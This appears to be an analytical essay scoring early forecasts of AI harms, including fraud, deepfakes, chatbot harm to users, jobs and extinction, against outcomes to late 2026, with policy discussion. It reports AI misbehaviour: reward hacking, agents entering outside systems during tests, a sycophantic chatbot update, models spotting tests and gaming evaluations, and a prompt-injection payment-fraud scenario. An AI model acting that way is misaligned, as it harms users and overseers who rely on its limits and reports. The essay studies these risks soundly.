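Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) wrote the best-known early forecast, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which looked about five years ahead at how people might use AI to attack others. They thought AI would remove a trade-off between how many people a criminal can target and how often the attack works. An ordinary phishing email, which tricks people into giving up money or passwords, goes to millions of people and fools very few. A tailored one fools a much larger share, but someone has to research the victim and write it. If software did that work, a criminal could send tailored messages in bulk, even in a language they didn't speak.

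Fred Heiding and colleagues tested this in 2024 by emailing 101 volunteers. About 12 percent clicked the link in a generic message, compared with 54 percent for messages by human experts and 54 percent for messages that AI had researched and written without help. The sample was small, and the study measured clicks rather than financial losses, but the trade-off had clearly weakened.

Brundage and colleagues also suggested that chatbots might "perhaps eventually masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". In January 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which criminals faked the employee's colleagues. This happened 11 months after the five years ended, but the forecast would still count as a success under Mullins's 30 percent margin.

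AI-aided hacking took longer to appear. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Defenders use the same AI abilities to find flaws and fix them. According to The Next Web, security researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and its maintainers issued emergency fixes in October 2026. Brundage and colleagues had left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run, which is still unclear.

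*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also described physical attacks, and these scenarios have fared worse so far than its warnings about fraud and hacking. In one, a cleaning robot carries a bomb to a finance minister, and attacks like this have not become common. But the paper presented its scenarios as illustrations rather than definitive forecasts, and it neither ranked them nor gave probabilities. Its warnings about fraud and hacking therefore count only as correct entries on an unranked list, though it explained tailored phishing unusually well.

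### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released those versions in stages, ending with the largest in November.

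In the meantime, OpenAI monitored websites and forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate movements. It saw some discussion of misuse, which came mostly from people who didn't seem to have the skills to carry it out and had declined by May. Solaiman and colleagues reported "minimal evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that they might not have noticed misuse by sophisticated criminals or governments.

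This forecast was probably a false alarm about GPT-2. A group at Brown University published a similar model before the delay ended and no wave of misuse followed, so the delay probably doesn't explain the lack of harm.

In a better forecast that got less attention, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the danger would grow once someone offered an easy way to generate text in bulk, because unskilled people could then misuse it. They called this a substantial threat but said they could not predict when it would arrive. ChatGPT offered that kind of easy access three years later. Crediting the original alarm about GPT-2 with foreseeing the misuse of later models would be the same mistake as crediting Mary Preston's study of radio with foreseeing addiction to Instagram. The forecast about easy access deserves more credit because it named a condition for wider misuse that GPT-2 did not meet.

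### Trusting machines too much

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks, from discrimination to environmental damage, and marked each as "observed" or "anticipated". The anticipated risks included disinformation, scams, malicious code and users trusting chatbots too much because they seem human. Most of these have since occurred in some form.

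Weidinger and colleagues explained some risks precisely. They noted that mass email was already cheap to send, so AI would save swindlers little there. The main expense was having a person take over when a victim replied. A program that could keep up the conversation for a few rounds would pick out the most gullible people automatically. But they did not rank their 21 risks, so they can be credited only for having listed a harm that later occurred.

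Their warning about trust has become more important than its place on the list suggested. They thought people might believe a humanlike chatbot had empathy and turn to it for psychotherapy. They also mentioned a 2020 test in which a medical chatbot agreed that a fictitious patient should kill themselves. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, writes that chatbots have since encouraged real people to kill themselves. The parents of two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, sued chatbot companies in 2024 and 2025 over their sons' deaths.

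Lawsuits don't show how common such harm is. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1.2 million

people a week. This is a count of people in distress, not of people ChatGPT has harmed. About one American adult in 20 seriously considers suicide in a given year, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot whatever its effect on them. In a four-week trial with 981 people, Cathy Fang and colleagues found that the heaviest chatbot users ended up lonelier, but participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have used it more. As with social media, there is evidence of grave harm in individual cases and little agreement about the average.

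Joseph Weizenbaum noticed this attachment in the 1960s, when people confided in ELIZA, his simple program that imitated a therapist. In his 1976 book, his main fear was misplaced trust in machine judgment, and several of the worst recent cases fit it. Grossman blames over-reliance on AI targeting for an American strike on an Iranian school that killed more than 100 children. He also cites an allegation that the insurer UnitedHealth used a model with a very high error rate to deny claims.

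Both cases are disputed. Press reports also blame the school strike on outdated intelligence and ignored warnings, and Newsweek reported in late November 2026 that the Pentagon had not yet released its findings. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges an error rate of 90 percent, but that figure is based only on denials that patients appealed, and very few patients appeal. If AI did contribute substantially to the strike, Weizenbaum's warning would have the best claim to be a hit when harms are ranked by lives lost.

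### Forged pictures

Many people expected forged video to deceive voters. So far it has done more harm to the people it depicts, most of them women.

Face-swapped pornographic videos, known as deepfakes, appeared in late 2017, while Brundage and colleagues were still writing. They discussed the videos as an early sign that people would stop believing what they see, and as evidence that websites could slow the spread of a harmful technique. They did not discuss the harm to the women in them. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96 percent as pornography made without consent.

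Samantha Cole, the journalist who first reported on deepfakes in December 2017, made a more accurate forecast. The victims then were film stars, but she observed that an amateur programmer could easily make a deepfake video of someone they wanted to harass. Her warning was a ranked hit in an article about a single danger. Like Gross and Acquisti in their warning about Facebook profiles, she extrapolated from a small harm that already existed.

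Image generators then removed the need for programming skill. The company Stability AI first offered its generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers, which would have given it time to watch for abuse before publishing the underlying model. But the model leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). By October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had found nearly 3,000 illegal AI-made images of child abuse on one forum in one month. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 15 percent of American high school students knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. In December 2026 the European Commission announced that an EU-wide ban on apps that digitally undress people had taken effect.

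Fears about AI's effect on elections peaked in January 2024, when the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top global risk for the next two years and warned that AI would amplify them. That month, automated calls imitating President Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary, which Biden still won. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found only 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes during Britain's election that summer. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the false material its fact-checkers identified about major elections that year.

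Meta benefits from a low figure, and fact-checkers miss forgeries that nobody recognises. Still, no one has shown that a deepfake changed a national election result in 2024. Romania's constitutional court did annul a presidential election that December, but the suspected manipulation was mostly coordinated accounts promoting a candidate on TikTok. Perhaps false stories were never in short supply. Weidinger and colleagues had noted that some experts expected hiring people to produce disinformation to remain cheaper than using language models.

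Prevention may partly explain why the election warning did not come true in 2024, since American regulators banned AI voices in unsolicited automated calls within weeks of the New Hampshire incident. The warning was still wrong as a forecast for that year, though it could come true later.

### Jobs

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Harvard International Review's *The Captain of My Soul* (2018) cites a later report that put the share as high as 85 percent in Ethiopia. Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs machines could technically do, perhaps within a decade or two. They did not estimate how many employers would find automation worthwhile or how many new jobs would appear, so their figure is not a forecast of unemployment, though people often read it as one.

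In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years computers would read scans better. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he has since admitted he was wrong about the job. Demand for radiologists stayed high as software took over parts of their work.

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, HRD America reported. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people American employers usually lay off or discharge each month. Companies may also exaggerate AI's role, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting that sales are falling.

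Layoff counts leave out people who were never hired. In November 2026 Axios described research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The researchers attributed the gap to people whom employers never hired, and named AI as one possible cause. Because no one loses an existing job, this harm is as hard to notice as the conversations displaced in the radio age. But the estimate depends on the pre-pandemic trend, which might have slowed without AI.

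Some workers have kept their jobs but enjoyed them less, as Weidinger and colleagues thought might happen. Engelsberg Ideas' *The real risk of AI* describes translators who expected AI to take over the dull parts of their work but were left with more mechanical work instead. Predictions of mass unemployment have not come true so far. Warnings about job quality look more accurate, but they have attracted less attention.

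### Goals pursued in unintended ways

Alan Turing said in a 1951 radio talk that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Later writers explained why machines might cause trouble without anyone intending it. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable system with almost any goal would tend to seek resources and resist being switched off, since both would help it reach the goal.

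In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues made the warning easier to test by describing five kinds of accident. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess, for example, might cover its camera instead of cleaning. The same year, OpenAI described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly. It never finished the race but scored about 20 percent more than human players.

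More serious examples followed in 2026. During security tests, AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, entered outside organisations' systems. In August the independent evaluator METR reported on one case involving OpenAI's agents and concluded that they had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored. In September Anthropic reported on four cases involving its own models. Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

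These cases strongly support the 2016 warning about how harm would arise. They support Omohundro's broader claim less clearly, although breaking into a system to learn how a test is scored is arguably a small example of seeking resources. The testers had told the agents to attack something, so the cases are weak evidence of how often agents would misbehave during ordinary office work. The known damage is small compared with the damage from fraud.

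### Foreseen, listed and missed

| Harm | Closest early forecast | Outcome by late 2026 | Provisional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and hacking | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Documented cases, some very costly | Listed hit |
| Sexual deepfakes | Cole, 2017 | Common enough for an EU ban | Ranked hit, in an article about one danger |
| Harm to chatbot users | Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Deaths and lawsuits; average effect unknown | Listed hit |
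| Misplaced reliance on machine judgment | Weizenbaum, 1976 | Disputed cases, one with many deaths | Ranked hit, if AI was a main cause |
| Agents exceeding their limits | Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016 | Outside systems entered during tests | Right mechanism; little damage so far |
| Deception of voters | World Economic Forum, 2024 | No national result known to have changed | Miss for 2024 |
| Mass unemployment | Popular readings of Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Unemployment still low | No hit so far |

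The two broadest reports missed several of these harms because of their limited scope. Brundage and colleagues covered only deliberate attacks, not accidents or mass unemployment. Weidinger and colleagues left out models that handle images, harms from training a model, and anything that depended on capabilities several years away. Powerful image generators reached the public about a year after their report was written, the dispute over pirated books concerns training, and agents able to break into real systems arrived within five years. Both teams stated these limits and had sensible reasons for them, but a government that planned from either report alone would have prepared for only part of what happened.

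### What the press stressed

News coverage gives a rough idea of which AI harms people worried about most. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to summarise every negative effect mentioned, producing 47,731 summaries. Broad social risks were the most prominent, followed by threats to legal rights, unsafe content, effects on thinking, threats to human existence and environmental damage. The emphasis on each risk varied with the outlet's political leaning.

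The ranking is too coarse to identify a single leading fear, because "societal risks" is a broad category. The researchers also could not retrieve about three-quarters of the articles they selected, often because of paywalls, and left out everything published in other languages.

Extinction ranked second to last in those years. By September 2026 it was a mainstream fear, and Grossman dates the change to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of extinction above 10 percent. Anyone judging AI forecasts by public concern would have reached different verdicts in 2024 and 2026, although the forecasts had not changed.

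### Todd's scores

Forecasts of what AI can do have a much clearer record than forecasts of harm. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

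Todd predicted faster AI progress than most forecasters, but still underestimated it. He expected AI to solve 32 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

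He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would slow partway back to its earlier pace. He also misread the early scores. Scores on such tests usually follow a curve on which a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, so a small early gain can come shortly before a very large one.

Almost everything Todd scored concerns progress or revenue. The item closest to harm is the effect on employment and economic output, one of the main social consequences. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated the technology but were about right in expecting no large effect of this kind by now. This is further evidence for Wise's finding that forecasts of technologies need to be scored separately from forecasts of their effects.

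### Do those who warn of catastrophe have the better record?

In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Bregman (2026) argues that people should listen to the experts whose claims about AI sound insane, because those experts have been right. He says the experts who call AI a con or a bubble sound reasonable but have been wrong for a decade.

Bregman's main example of the first group is the commentator Ed Zitron. Dan Luu, who had earlier graded the futurists, checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found all but one wrong. For the second group, Bregman points to Daniel Kokotajlo, who predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly. Kokotajlo later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI speeds up its own development and kills most of humanity in 2030. Bregman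 writes that the world is now five months ahead of that scenario.

That last claim is weaker than it sounds. Less than three weeks earlier, Todd had estimated progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Both men relied on updates from the scenario's own makers, and Bregman used a later one. An estimate that can move from behind schedule to ahead of it so quickly is a poor basis for judging how close the later events are.

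Bregman also chose his examples after the results were known, so hindsight may have shaped his selection. Zitron's record is very poor, but he does not represent everyone who doubts that AI will kill people. The two groups leave out, for example, Jerry Kaplan and Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). In Lehmann's interview *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026), Kaplan called the idea of machines rising up "complete and absolute nonsense", but he takes AI agents seriously and worries about cybersecurity.

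Even if people who warn about AI have predicted its capabilities as well as Bregman believes, their forecasts of catastrophe may be less reliable. Kokotajlo's successful forecasts concern what AI can do and how many people use it. Bregman grants that the group's correct forecasts were about capabilities, and that the world still feels fairly normal.

*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander 2026) lists occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when Pinker, a psychologist, doubted that AI would improve much, shortly before it did. But Pinker's case against catastrophe rests partly on a different claim, which could be true even though his forecasts were poor. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that AI systems that are better at one skill tend to be better at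 many others, and that nobody has a good reason to expect improvement to stop just below the human level. This is a strong reply about capability, but it does not settle what a more capable system would do.

Another objection is that people can't extend a trend without knowing what drives it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the tables have turned on ai sceptics* gives the example of an accelerating car, which would eventually exceed the speed of light if the trend continued. The objection is correct, but it doesn't weaken the capability forecasts much, because Todd had named four causes of progress in advance, such as giving models more time to work on each answer, and all four kept operating. It weakens forecasts of extinction more, because nobody has a measured trend to extend for those.

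Two other popular objections are weaker. In *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, Foster (2026) finds it absurd that Bregman predicts possible doom and then recommends protests, donations and calls to politicians. A forecast can be right even if the forecaster has no good plan, though Foster's criticism of the remedies may be fair. In *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, Kitson (2026) compares the fear of AI with earlier scares, such as the fear that tiny machines would consume the planet. Kitson concedes that, unlike in those scares, many of the loudest alarms about AI now come from the people building it.

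The forecast of extinction itself is almost impossible to score. According to Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 25 percent chance over the next 20 years, with the same risk each year, and another gives it no chance at all. The first forecaster then expects any single year to pass safely with probability

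0.75^(1/20) ≈ 0.986.

After one safe year, someone who had initially trusted the two forecasters equally would still give the first a 49.6 percent chance of being the right one to believe. After ten safe years, that chance would fall to about 46 percent. If the first forecaster turned out to be right, nobody would be alive to record it.

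## How should AI harms be anticipated, given this record?

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem that better forecasting can only partly solve. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, as quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*. By the time the need is clear, change is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a new technology is still taking shape, and its effects become visible only once people use it widely and have organised their lives around it.

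According to Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge's answer was to choose technologies whose faults could be found quickly and corrected cheaply, rather than to try to forecast better. He preferred many small units to a few large ones, and he favoured low fixed costs and keeping alternatives available. He saw long lead times, heavy investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs. Genus and Stirling's main criticism is that he never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could gain a real say in it.

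AI is a mixed case by these standards. Developers have announced data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars, the kind of commitment Collingridge distrusted. But a company can quickly change a model that runs on its own servers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model this way, because its developer has published the numbers that make it work and anyone can run a copy.

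The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by independent experts for governments, describes a related "evidence dilemma", which arises because AI can advance faster than researchers can study its effects. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or unnecessary rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected. Collingridge worried that a technology would become hard to change, whereas the danger here is that AI will cause harm before researchers can prove the risk.

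The *International AI Safety Report* suggests that early-warning systems could help. Some require new safeguards when evidence of a danger appears, and others require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that governments can also improve the evidence without regulating AI directly, and mentions encouraging insurance as one way to make companies give more weight to public safety. Insurance should work better for common losses than for rare disasters, because insurers need past claims to set a price.

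### Resilience or caution?

One response to poor foresight is to prepare for harm instead of trying to predict and block it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience as their main approach to catastrophic risks. Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), quotes their definition of resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments should not base policy on estimated probabilities of AI disaster, because nothing comparable to insurers' records supports those estimates.

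Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), comes from computer security. They recall that internet worms once caused billions of dollars in damage. In response, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and distributed fixes faster, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Programs that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and they have been used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test.

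Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. An attacker who gets advice from AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. Keeping dangerous models out of circulation, by contrast, depends on a single barrier. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best ones.

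They concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the American government is bad at the patient coordination that resilience requires. Another problem is that people can recover only from harms they notice and survive. Companies responded to computer worms because the worms did visible damage. Television probably lowered voter turnout for decades before anyone measured the effect, and until then nobody would have known to respond.

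The case for caution also starts from the difficulty of predicting harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that open-weight models cannot be recalled and that their safeguards are easier to remove. A company that delays a release can still publish the weights later. The writer Derek Thompson, whom Kapoor and Narayanan are answering, says AI can develop abilities unknown even to its developers. He thinks this may justify stopping companies from selling some products.

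A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now or test it for six months first, and the delay would cost the public 1 unit of benefit. There is a 2 percent chance that the model would make possible a disaster costing 200 units, and the tests would catch half of such dangers. On average, waiting saves

0.02 × 0.5 × 200 = 2 units,

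so it is worth the cost. If people could repair the damage for 20 units, waiting would save only 0.2, and the developer should publish and fix problems later. Waiting also loses its advantage if others are likely to cause the same disaster anyway. If there is a 60 percent chance of that, the saving falls to 0.8 units.

The 2 percent is invented, as Narayanan and Kapoor would object, but publishing the model also relies on a guess that the probability is low enough. Their other objection, that restrictions fall on everyone, including the many people who would have used the technology well, is harder to answer. The American government once restricted encryption because criminals might use it, and after the restrictions ended, encryption made online banking and shopping possible. Many of the loudest early fears about media were also misplaced, so a government that acted on them would often have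 restricted the wrong thing. Pausing to test for many dangers at once partly avoids this problem, because nobody has to know in advance which danger is real.

In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews (2024) finds that precaution and risk management are more alike than their supporters suggest, because both need much the same risk assessments. A cautious government uses these to decide whether to allow a technology, while one that manages risks uses them to decide how people may use it. Andrews concludes that people foresee harm too poorly to do without either approach.

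The choice between resilience and caution should depend mainly on whether the harm can be reversed. Resilience suits harms such as fraud, most hacking and bad chatbot updates, which people notice and can largely repair. Caution suits the release of AI model weights that might help someone start an epidemic. Neither approach does much about slow displacement.

### How far does the comparison with earlier media hold?

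Andrews observes that the strength of an analogy depends on how far the relevant similarities outweigh the differences. Medical researchers, for example, test drugs on mice but then run trials on people, because the two species differ. He recommends comparing several analogies, which is good advice here because AI differs from television and social media in at least three ways.

Unlike television, AI systems can take actions, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, as well as carry information. The history of industrial accidents may therefore be a better guide to harm done by AI agents than the history of broadcasting. Some of this harm should be easier to foresee, because a bad action can do damage at once, and early measurement has worked best for harms that appear quickly.

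Measurements of AI models are less reliable than measurements of earlier technologies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could escape notice. Redelmeier and Tibshirani did not have this problem when they studied mobile phones, because a phone works the same way whether or not it is being studied.

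AI developers issue many of the warnings about AI themselves, whereas phone companies rarely warned about phones. Developers see new models before anyone else, so their warnings about what a model can do deserve attention. But they also have a commercial interest in how people interpret those warnings, since a dangerous model sounds powerful and rules that require expensive tests may burden small rivals most. These motives don't make the warnings false, but they are a reason for outsiders to ask for the evidence. Outsiders should also look particularly hard for harms that come from how the companies earn money, because developers have less reason to publicise them.

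The third difference is how quickly AI products change while people are using them. Fast adoption is not new, since television also spread quickly in the 1950s. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to update the *International AI Safety Report* before its next annual edition. If developers replace their models every six months, a two-year study will describe a product four versions old by the time it is finished.

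Speed also matters more for some harms than for others. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the development of products and from their adoption. They expect effects on jobs to take decades, because employers have to reorganise work before AI can replace many workers. Criminals can misuse AI without any such reorganisation, so forecasts of misuse need frequent revision. Forecasts about work need long horizons and steady measurement.

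### Lessons from social media

The security specialist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders think AI is similar enough to social media to justify acting on the comparison. In *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024), they name five features that made social media harmful and that AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly.

Of the earlier harms, those from advertising and surveillance carry over best to AI, because they come from the business model rather than the technology. Sanders and Schneier expected that companies would face pressure to put advertisements in chatbot conversations, and that users would then find it hard to tell whether a chatbot had recommended a product because it was good or because someone had paid. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing labelled advertisements in ChatGPT, which it said would not influence the answers.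 The forecast about advertising was correct, but hidden influence on chatbots' recommendations remains a possibility to watch for.

Lock-in may be stronger with AI than with social media. People stay on a social network because their friends are there. Sanders and Schneier expected them to stay with an AI assistant because it has learned about their lives, or because they think of it as a friend. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew an older model, GPT-4o. Users protested, some of whom had become attached to it, so the company restored it for paying customers within days. This is a small example of Collingridge's dilemma, since OpenAI found the model hard to withdraw about 15 months after releasing it.

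The lesson about virality applies less well to AI. Most conversations with a chatbot are private, so false claims made in them have to spread through other channels. Sanders and Schneier worried about fake crowds and fake political videos, but forged videos had less effect on the 2024 elections than many people feared.

They also wrote, "This time, we know it's all coming." The record of past forecasts doesn't support that much confidence. Knowing what went wrong with social media helps people anticipate harms that have the same causes, but not harms from AI agents or from machines doing people's jobs.

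Their remedies need less foresight than that sentence implies. They recommend enforcing competition law, limiting advertising, and letting users move their data to a rival service. In *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (2025), Sanders and Schneier add that authorities should apply existing laws to AI. For example, American election regulators had decided that impersonating an opponent with a deepfake is no more acceptable than hiring an actor to do it. They also suggest that states tax AI companies to pay for services such as job training. Data portability fits Collingridge's advice particularly well, because users who chose a bad assistant can easily switch, whatever the harm turns out to be.

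### Tools for anticipating harm

Several new tools help developers think about what their products might do, and many use language models to suggest harms. One of them, AHA!, produces short stories about how an AI system's failure might hurt particular people. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) explains that such examples are meant to widen the range of consequences developers consider. The tools list possible harms but don't indicate which is likely to be largest.

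*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes another tool, which produces one risk at a time. The tool's instructions to the language model list "Creates bias in the system" as too vague and "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as better. The second version is much easier to check, but it still has no date, probability or rank.

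*Farsight* (2024) tested a tool that shows developers news of past AI incidents and suggests who their product might hurt. Forty-two people at Google who were building AI applications first listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then examined a program that detects abusive text, using either a version of the tool or an ordinary written guide, and finally worked unaided on an article summariser. Participants who had used the tool became better at identifying harms on their own.

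Seven people experienced in assessing AI then rated the 989 harms that participants had collected, without knowing which tool each had come from. Each harm received likelihood and severity scores from three of them. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question where chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, a kappa of 0.14 means agreeing 57 percent of the time. Any ranking based on one expert's scores would therefore depend heavily on the choice of expert.

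BLIP collects, summarises and sorts descriptions of technology's past bad effects from online articles. *BLIP* (2024) found that computer scientists who used this catalogue considered more harms, and a wider variety, than those who relied on memory or an online search. In a second study, six researchers each found several harms relevant to their own projects in less than 15 minutes on average. But BLIP also produces lists, and it can include only harms that someone has written about, so a catalogue compiled from newspapers in 1955 would have included many entries on violent programmes but none on voter turnout.

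*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) comes closer to ranking risks. It matched 10,443 AI products with 2,034 recorded incidents. For a new product, the system orders past incidents by relevance and scores each potential risk for likelihood, harmfulness and urgency. Users can change these scores. A language model rated the system's recommendations above those of a simpler system 86.2 percent of the time, and 85.3 percent of the time for products from the following 20 months.

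Those percentages measure how relevant the recommendations seem, not whether the harms occurred. A language model also supplied the relevance scores used to train RiskLens, so the system may partly have learned which recommendations such models score highly. Tang and colleagues already have the data for a better test. They could rank the likely harms of products launched by October 2024, using only incidents known by then, and check those rankings against the 1,688 incidents they added later.

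Experts may overlook everyday harms, so some methods consult other people. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026) gave people and a language model vignettes about biased AI systems in hiring and medical diagnosis, such as a hiring program trained on data that leaves some groups out, and asked which harms might follow for those involved. They arranged the answers in a grid by who was affected and by type of bias. The answers varied with the setting and the person's role. The grid can show which harms people most often associate with a bias, but not which would do the most damage. An association many people find plausible may also be wrong, as the fear that phones cause brain cancer probably was.

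People who write scenarios don't try to predict which future will happen. Andrews distinguishes forecasting a particular future from preparing for several plausible ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for AI's abilities by 2030. They range from stagnation to faster progress. Planners can use scenarios like these to spot a plan that works in only one future, but they can't use them to rank harms without adding probabilities.

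In Singapore in 2026, AI safety researchers from 13 countries agreed on research priorities for many risks, from cyberattacks to mental health, without ranking the harms. They thought their field had badly neglected AI's effects on society. They recommended studying more closely how people use AI and running trials that begin with a few users and gradually expand, as drug trials do. One study they cited, by Dai and colleagues, found that talk of emotional dependence rose sharply on a ChatGPT forum nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem. This suggests forums can provide early warnings. But Dai and colleagues knew which topic had become news, and a fair test would also count topics that surged but did not turn out to be problems.

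*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) noted that researchers had done little to test the questionnaires and scorecards organisations use to assess AI. Newer studies show that tools can help people think of more harms, but not whether those harms later happen, which is the most important test of a forecast.

### A forecast that someone could score

The missing step is to turn an item on such a list into a claim that can be shown true or false. The example below uses illustrative numbers and concerns AI agents that can spend their users' money.

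| Part | Forecast made in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Harm | Swindlers take money from people through their AI agents |
| Mechanism | A web page or email contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and pays |
| Measure | In a random survey of 20,000 American adults who use such agents, at least 0.5 percent lost $100 or more this way, according to their payment records |
| Date | Losses during 2029, with results by 30 June 2030 |
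| Probability | 25 percent |
| Rank | 40 percent chance of being the largest harm from these agents, by money lost |

The threshold is high enough for a survey to measure. If 0.5 percent of users lost money in this way, the survey would find about 100 victims, with a margin of error of about 20. Investigators could check the mechanism by examining the agents' records. If most victims had told their agents to pay a swindler, the forecaster would have predicted the harm but misunderstood its cause.

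The forecaster should also say what would change the probability. For example, it might fall to 5 percent if companies made users confirm every payment. If companies had acted on the warning, a low number of victims in 2029 would not count against it.

The rank can be scored too, if the forecaster divides the probability among all the candidates for the largest harm. Suppose the forecaster gives fraud 40 percent, mistakes by the agent 30 percent, theft of personal data 20 percent, and anything else 10 percent. By the logarithmic score, where lower is better, the forecaster gets 0.92 if fraud proves largest and 1.20 if mistakes do. A guesser who gave each of the four candidates 25 percent would get 1.39 whichever proved largest. The forecaster can therefore name the wrong harm and still do better than the guesser, but would do worse, at 2.30, if the largest harm was one that nobody had listed.

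The survey would count some people whom swindlers would have cheated even without an agent. To help correct for this, a company could offer its agent to randomly chosen customers first, so that researchers could compare their total losses with those of customers still waiting. The survey would also miss most people who paid too much because their agent favoured an advertiser, since few would notice. To find those losses, researchers would have to give agents the same shopping list with and without sponsors and compare the bills.
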